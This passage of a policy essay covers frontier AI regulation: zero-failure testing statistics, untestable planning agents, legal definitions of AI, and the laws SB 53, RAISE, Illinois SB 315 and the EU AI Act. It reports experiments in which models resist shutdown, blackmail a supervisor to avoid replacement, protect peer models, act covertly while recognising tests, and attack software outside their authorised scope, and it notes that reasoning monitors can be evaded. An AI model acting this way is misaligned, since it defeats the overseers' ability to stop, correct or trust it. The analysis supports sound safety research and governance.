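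After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure in those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, urges surgeons to learn this rule so that they do not call an operation safe just because it has not yet harmed a patient.

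It is easy to read too much into a test record with no failures. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. Skynet ran for only 25 days before it became self-aware. If each day counts as a trial, 25 days without failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that its daily chance of failure was below about 11%.

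Even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per action may be far too high. At that rate, an agent that takes a billion actions a year would fail a thousand times. To be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe was below 1% a year, an official would need to see 300 years of operation without one. A thousand copies running at once could accumulate that much operation in about four months, but none of them would reveal a failure that depends on something that did not happen in those months, such as a war.

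The calculation also assumes that the trials match the conditions of real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone may also have planted a hidden trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding. And some models can tell when they are being tested (called evaluation awareness), so a clean record may reflect only how they behave in tests.

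Combining safeguards or using earlier evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, independently of each other, both fail together once in a million times. Testing each would take about 3,000 clean trials, though confidence in the combined figure would be a little lower. But the safeguards may not be independent, since a system that deceives one monitor may deceive the other in the same way. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback consider how statisticians can use what they knew before the trials began. For instance, if earlier evidence were equivalent to a million clean trials, two million more would be enough. For a new kind of AI system, there may be little earlier evidence, and the developer and the regulator would probably disagree about how much weight to give it.

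### Agents that tests cannot clear

A clean record is the weakest evidence of safety when a system has a reason to behave well only until it no longer needs to. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" have such a reason. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a numerical reward for doing what its operators want. An agent that plans to maximize its reward over a long period could get more by taking control of the reward than by earning it. It would also have a reason to deceive or obstruct anyone who could take the reward away.

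While such an agent lacks the means to take control, its best plan is to cooperate. A safe agent would cooperate too, so three million clean trials would not tell the two apart. To find out what the agent would do with a real opportunity to take control, a tester would have to provide one. A capable agent may notice a fake opportunity, and a real one could cause the loss of control that the test was meant to rule out. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, therefore calls for governance that takes account of systems "that cannot be safely tested".

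Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report relevant systems to the authorities. These rules would apply at the building stage, the first of the five links in the *Terminator* plot, and would not require a certificate of safety.

This is a strong argument against relying on behavioural tests alone, but it depends on what kind of agent training produces. Today's agents mostly begin as language models that learn to imitate human text, and it is unsettled how far later training makes them pursue reward for its own sake. Evidence could also come from studying a model's internal workings, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that understanding these better could support stronger bounds. An official could still refuse a system because it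 failed a test, even if passing tests could never justify approving one.

A ban would also be hard to confine to agents. Hatfield-Dodds points out that only a "trivial for-loop" separates a tool from an agent. A user can ask a model what action to take next, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat. A developer might therefore comply with the ban and still release a tool that its customers turn into an agent within minutes. He was criticising plans to build only tools, but the objection also applies to a ban on building agents. Cohen and colleagues could reply that controls on resources would still cover the most capable models, whatever their developers call them.

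Lawmakers would also have to define "sufficiently capable". Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task that evaluators estimated would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. It is unclear whether planning of that length would fall under the ban. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating agents by how far they operate by themselves. That would be easier to observe than their aims, but the rule would apply to an agent's use, so it might come too late for one that should never have existed.

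The Centre for Future Generations, a policy group, has proposed a softer version, in which governments would prohibit long-term planning agents "until proven safe". This raises the problem of proof again, because unless the statute specifies what counts as proof, the prohibition could last forever or end as soon as a regulator accepts a test record.

### Defining AI in a statute

Each of these rules must define the systems it covers. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collected a hundred legal and policy definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would include a sundial or a cheap calculator, and a third did not define AI.

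The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 shows how a legal definition can be too broad. Its definition of artificial intelligence covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have defined. Read literally, this includes a household thermostat, which decides when to turn on the heating to reach the temperature its owner chose. The breadth does little harm in this Act, which mainly organises research, but a licensing law with the same definition would require a permit for the thermostat.

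The proposed GUARD Act of 2026, a US bill about security risks from certain robots, has the opposite fault of covering too little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* notes that the bill covers robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", so it would not apply to a robot with six legs. Definitions based on training compute can also cover too little. Osogami observes that some agents get most of their ability from computation they perform while working on a task, which a count of training operations leaves out.

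Superintelligence is even harder to define, because there is no example to examine. A ban on building it couldn't use a definition based on ability, since nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists. Alfonseca and colleagues add that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent, for the same reason that none can decide whether it is harmful. A ban would therefore have to rely on a proxy such as compute, and the proxy will sometimes be wrong.

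In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2019) recommend avoiding fixed definitions where possible and letting courts decide case by case, based on what a system does. Where a definition is necessary, they want regulators to write it and replace it often. Case-by-case judgment suits liability, since a court considers a harm that has already happened. It is a poor fit for a criminal ban, because developers need to know before they start training whether it would be a crime. Weitzel also doubts that one definition can serve every purpose, and asks when a law should err towards covering too much. A duty to register could reasonably do so, since filling in an unnecessary form is a small burden. An overbroad ban would stop useful work, though a narrow one could miss the system it was written for.

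## Experiments: shutdown, testing and obedience to rules

Most of the legal proposals so far assume that an operator can tell an AI system to stop, that a system that behaves well in tests will behave well in use, and that an agent with a task will obey the law and its orders. Researchers have been testing these assumptions on frontier models since at least 2024. Their experiments are mostly small and artificial, and the results can depend on the wording of a single instruction.

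### Telling a model to stop

In May 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave several models a series of basic maths problems. After the third problem, a notice warned each model that asking for the next one would shut it down. Palisade had instructed the models to allow this. According to Futurism, all three OpenAI models kept themselves running at least once, and Codex-mini did so most often, in 12 of 100 runs. The models from Google, Anthropic and xAI never did. Resistance was more common when Palisade left out the instruction to allow shutdown.

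A hundred runs give only a rough estimate. With 95% confidence, Codex-mini's true rate of resistance lay between 6% and 20%, and a model that never resisted in 100 runs could still do so up to about 3% of the time.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later gave a similar task to thirteen models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) calls this the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. When the instructions did not mention shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) kept answering questions in 88% to 95% of runs. A sentence telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the instruction put shutdown ahead of "literally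 any other instruction". If that rate held outside the laboratory, an operator who tried to stop a thousand copies would expect about twenty to carry on.

A team at Google DeepMind then looked for the cause. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning treated the maths as the main goal and often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Thorstad reports that clearer instructions, which also explained how to comply, ended the resistance in three leading models, even when they added that a more capable system would replace the models. When the team sent the shutdown order after the models had finished the maths, all three complied every time, in 1,000 runs for Gemini and 500 for each of two OpenAI models.

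This is good evidence that the models were trying to finish their task and had no separate wish to survive. Palisade's researchers largely agree, although their clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's. For a legislator, the explanation is only partly reassuring. Almost any task is easier to finish while the system is running, so the same conflict could arise whenever an agent has a task.

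The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave this reasoning a mathematical form in 2024. Suppose that an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0, and that there is a 50% chance someone will press the off button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 5. If it can lower the chance to 10%, its expected value rises to 9, so it interferes. Thornley proved that an agent with such preferences will reliably interfere, given six assumptions about how it chooses. One is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

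Thorstad points out that some natural replies involve rejecting this assumption. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working and still stop on request. GPT-5 behaved roughly like this once its instructions mentioned shutdown, but Grok 4 mostly did not.

Thorstad also warns against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from one study of one harmless task. He adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, but this is true only of the runs with an explicit instruction about shutdown. In the runs without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted at about the same rate as Grok 4. Those runs matter because an operator in an emergency may well face a system whose instructions never mentioned shutdown.

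In Anthropic's best-known experiment, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tried similar scenarios on 16 models. In one variant, they assigned no goal and described the replacement as having the same aims. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, which is hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, notes that the scenario made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The models may have treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve or a role to play.

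Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggest this behaviour comes from a general aversion to harming other agents, possibly learned from human data. If models also behave this way outside experiments, a company could not safely rely on one model to switch off another.

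All these experiments measure whether a model cooperates, not whether an operator can cut the power or a cloud provider can end a customer's access. A model ignoring a notice in a maths test is not evidence that it could prevent either. Any shutdown duty, including one under the pending AI Kill Switch Act, should therefore require a mechanism that works without the model's cooperation. A clear instruction to comply is also worth having, since it is easy to give and removed most of the resistance in these tests.

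### Whether good behaviour in tests carries over

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train deception out of OpenAI's models. They measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the training reduced these roughly thirtyfold, though some serious failures remained. But the models often realised that someone was testing their alignment. In one test, o3's written reasoning described an internal memo as a trap and its instructions as probably part of an alignment test. Covert actions may therefore have fallen because the models became more honest, or because they became better at recognising a test of honesty.

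*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), reports an evaluation awareness rate of 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, against 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models come from different developers, so the gap does not by itself measure growth during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post by Apollo and OpenAI (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), gives more direct evidence of growth. It reports that reasoning about the test situation increased while OpenAI trained o3 and newer models to be more capable. On this evidence, models can learn to recognise tests as they gain commercially useful skills, without the developer teaching them to.

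Hobbhahn reports that models took more harmful covert actions when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and fewer when they added it. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate p when it does not. If it recognises a share a of its tests, the observed failure rate is p × (1 − a). With a at 20.6%, an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.3%, which would hardly affect a regulator's decision. If a rose to 95%, the same 1% would mean a true rate of 20%. A regulator who sees only the 1% cannot tell which case applies. Estimating a from the model's written reasoning may give too low a figure, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down.

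Newer models are not always more aware that they are being tested. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When asked, both models could distinguish tests from real use. The same research examined four frontier models acting as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety work. But making a test look real is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it, had identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

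Developers now acknowledge the problem in their system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later. The amended card warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also clarifies which tests OpenAI built after training, which matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere. After publishing such a warning, a developer would struggle to argue in court that passing tests alone had shown its model to be safe.

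One possible remedy is to monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra finds that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, largely in tests where the testers told them to try. The overview also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. A statute that required only a low rate of violations would favour Astra, even though its violations might be harder to detect.

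### Legal rules and authorised scope

The proposal for law-following AI rests partly on frontier models' ability to read statutes. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether they also obey the law when a user makes an ordinary request with no illegal purpose. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to email an offer to customers. The agent must choose the recipients, and if it includes people who have refused such emails, it may break the law although nobody asked it to. The benchmark covers 600 categories of request in six areas of EU law, and compares what the agent fills in with a written standard. Giving an agent the text of the relevant regulation improved compliance but did not guarantee full compliance.

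*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) does something similar for US copyright law and finds that agents tend to put the task ahead of legal limits. Models in the shutdown experiments also carried on with their tasks. The copyright finding is evidence against any scheme that tries to make an agent lawful just by giving it the rules. It does not settle whether training, which supporters of law-following AI propose, could do better. *EU-Agent-Bench* also checks only single steps, so it cannot show whether an agent would notice and correct a violation later in a longer job.

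An operator's orders can be narrower than the law, as when a company hires someone to attack its own network and nothing else. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether it obeyed such limits. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. These were supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people's programs depend on. The testers ran them in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

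AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions don't fully explain the result, though the wording deserves as much attention here as in the shutdown tests.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This may be the study's most useful finding for a law that requires human oversight, because requiring agents to ask before acting achieves little if nobody reads their requests. A company that runs thousands of agents will be tempted to automate the replies.

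The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack real software. The rate should be lower with safeguards on, and AISI says the main limit on its results is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. This could bias the rate in either direction, because a model might behave better if it suspects a test, or attack more freely if it believes nobody can get hurt. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Real incidents make this hard to dismiss, including one in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a set of 122 cyber test runs by AISI.

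OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's statement that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be accurate because the tests differ, but a developer allowed to choose its own test can pick one that its model passes. Socket notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings, although the system card describes them. A law that requires testing therefore has to specify who designs the tests and who must publish the results.

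A later AISI test measured ability rather than obedience. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Because the models were doing what the testers had asked, the test doesn't show whether they would exceed their orders, only how much damage a model might do if it did.

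Even as a measure of ability, this result could be too high or too low. The network had no human defenders, its software lacked recent security updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thought that larger computing budgets or human help could improve the models' performance. Its earlier work had found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. A legal limit on dangerous capabilities would therefore have to specify how much computing power the tester must provide, or a developer could stay below the limit by testing with very little.

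### The October 2026 evidence review

These experiments vary in quality, and the press tends to favour the most striking ones. In the October 2026 review, Risto Uuk and colleagues try to correct for this by grading the evidence. They identified eight properties that published accounts describe as necessary for loss of control, and collected 19 studies of them. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

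Three reviewers independently graded each assessment on three kinds of validity as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, for example deception rather than memorised text. It has content validity if it covers the whole property, and external validity if its result would hold outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" grade made the finding "speculative". Mostly "caution" grades made it "weakly plausible" if the study found the property, or "weakly implausible" if it did not. A finding needed a majority of "reasonable" grades to count as "highly" plausible or implausible. The reviewers then combined the findings for each property.

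| Property | Meaning | Findings for / against | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting with little human direction | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that gave good results in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
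| Reward hacking | Exploiting a badly specified reward | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to bring about some result | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it does not mean "unlikely". "Speculative" covers both poor studies and decent studies that disagree, as those on replication do. The reviewers did not derive an overall verdict on loss of control from their verdicts on the eight properties, because nobody knows how the properties combine or whether all eight together would be enough to cause it.

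The verdict on situational awareness seems to conflict with the findings on evaluation awareness. It depends heavily on one study, which found that models failed situational awareness tasks and was the only one of the 25 assessments to earn a "highly" grade. The verdict is also the most sensitive to scoring. Harsher grading would make it "highly implausible", and more generous grading could make it "weakly plausible". More importantly, the reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and assessed models released up to the middle of that year. The Apollo and OpenAI study appeared a month later, and GPT-6 Astra a year after that, so the verdict is probably out of date.

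Opponents of new regulation can fairly point out that no study earned a "highly plausible" grade for any property. The evidence came out weak even though the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured dramatic results. Supporters can answer that the evidence is weak mostly because the settings were artificial, not because the results were reassuring. The reviewers did not give the top grade for external validity in any of their 25 assessments. They doubt that responsible research could ever earn that grade for the most dangerous properties, much as Cohen and colleagues doubted that anyone could safely test long-term planning agents.

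A legislature that waited for such proof might therefore never act. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators accept weaker evidence for this kind of risk than for risks with simpler causes, without taking resources from dangers backed by stronger evidence. They also recommend funding more realistic tests, independent testers, and incident reporting after release, but they note that there may be no chance to detect or recover from the most severe incidents.

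## Statutes in force: what developers must now do

Lawmakers have mostly acted before there is strong evidence on loss of control of AI, by requiring developers to supply more evidence. California was the first US state to do so, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that developers hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The European Union demands more and can impose much larger fines.

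### What California requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. More efficient training methods gradually weaken any such threshold.

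Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new company with a very capable model but no sales would therefore be exempt from those duties at first.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

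According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Each company chooses the content of its explanation, so it could set its threshold for danger very high and still comply, though the public could read what the threshold was.

When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

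Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This matters because a company usually runs its most capable model internally first, so it could lose control of the model before releasing it. But the requirement covers only assessments the company has made, and the company's own framework determines how often it makes them.

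### The definitions in SB 53

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
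- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last of these describes loss of control without using the term. However, the definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so lawfully handing strategic defence to Skynet would arguably not count as a catastrophic risk in California.

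Developers must report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Suppose a model copies its weights to a server abroad and nobody is hurt. Unauthorised removal of weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, but in this case there is no harm yet. The developer would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model used a connection that somebody had left open, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

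The state took a similarly narrow view of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Yet a regulator could learn with the least harm from incidents without casualties.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Even 24 hours would have been too long for Skynet's operators, so a reporting duty can help only if smaller failures come before a catastrophic one.

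### Whistleblowers, penalties and the first year

A company might conceal an incident from the state, so SB 53 protects employees who report one. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

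A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no rule.

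Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is 0.2% of yearly revenue. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, and a whistleblower who raised that chance to one in two would increase it to only $500,000. A company could easily accept that to avoid delaying an important product, unless it also feared the publicity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but face no penalty under that clause.

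Outsiders cannot easily judge how the reporting system is working, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. By then the Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

Ziosi and colleagues therefore discuss choices more than results. More than a year after the governor signed the law, they still treat basic questions as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. They want California to get better at evaluation, ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Two of the writers know the subject well but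 are not disinterested, because one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and the other has joined Anthropic.

### The European Union's stronger powers

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model does not present systemic risks despite exceeding the EU threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

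EU law requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California requires a company to describe and follow its own approach to mitigation, whereas the EU requires mitigation directly.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Every signatory must examine four systemic risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

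The code's reporting rules are also wider than California's. Signatories must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and such a breach can include a model copying out its own weights. The escape to a foreign server would probably be reportable in Europe even if nobody was hurt. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies.

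The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access and evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

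These powers depend mainly on a model reaching the European market. The act generally does not cover research and development before that point, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories may fall outside it. The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European Skynet used only for military defence would be exempt.

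### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because an office can update its rules faster than a legislature can pass a statute.

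An earlier version of New York's law was stricter. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final law reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban.

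Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The technology supplier Carahsoft summarises the law's reporting deadlines as 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Its main addition is that a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. An audit can expose a company that promises tests and does not run them, but it cannot show that the model is safe. A company with an undemanding framework may pass easily.

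California's SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also presents these parts of Illinois's law as an advance on California. The article is right that New York has no whistleblower provisions.

California legislators have also proposed bills on auditing. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would have state-approved private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Scherer proposed similar certificates but wanted a public agency to issue them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Such rules would address the incentive for private auditors to be lenient so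 that they are hired again.

### Which laws can stop a model

The duties in these laws fall into four groups: disclosing information, assessing risk, submitting to an audit, and stopping a model.

| Law | Disclosing | Assessing | Auditing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, incidents within 15 days | According to the developer's own framework | No requirement | No requirement |
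| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | According to the developer's own framework | No requirement | No requirement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | According to the developer's own framework | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | No requirement |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and serious incidents | Required, together with mitigation | The Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

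In the three American states, a developer must suspend a model only in circumstances where it has promised to in its framework, and only while that promise remains there. SB 53 gives no official the power to order a shutdown, and does not require the developer to be technically able to carry one out.

California came close to requiring developers to have a full shutdown capability. SB 1047 included this requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the requirement among the provisions that did not return in the bill's successor, SB 53. Critics had called the kill switch technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, so a duty to shut them all down would in effect ban publishing the weights. That objection was weaker against SB 1047's final text,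 which limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

Of the jurisdictions in the table, only the EU has real power to stop a model, and that power is mainly over the market. The Commission could make a company withdraw a model from sale across Europe, which would put strong financial pressure on the company. Withdrawal would not necessarily switch off a copy in an American data centre, and it would not stop a copy that had already escaped.

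Another part of the AI Act comes closer to requiring a kill switch. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as some that help run critical infrastructure, must give human overseers a stop button or a similar procedure for halting them. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties depend on how people use a system, so they would not automatically apply to a frontier model.

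None of the four laws forbids anyone to build a dangerous model. They all leave the decision to train it with the developer.

### Promises without legal force

Companies have sometimes promised to do more than the law requires, but they can withdraw these promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to say it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). As in an arms race, a company that pauses alone bears all the losses, while the danger remains if its rivals continue.

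SB 53 makes promises in a published framework binding, though a company can change them. A large developer can materially weaken its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law could therefore make a retreat like Anthropic's public but not prevent it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

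A company that broke the accord and lied about it might still face a penalty in California. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that an auditor had approved a company's safeguards could breach that rule, although openly breaking the accord would not.

### Federal opposition to state rules and licensing

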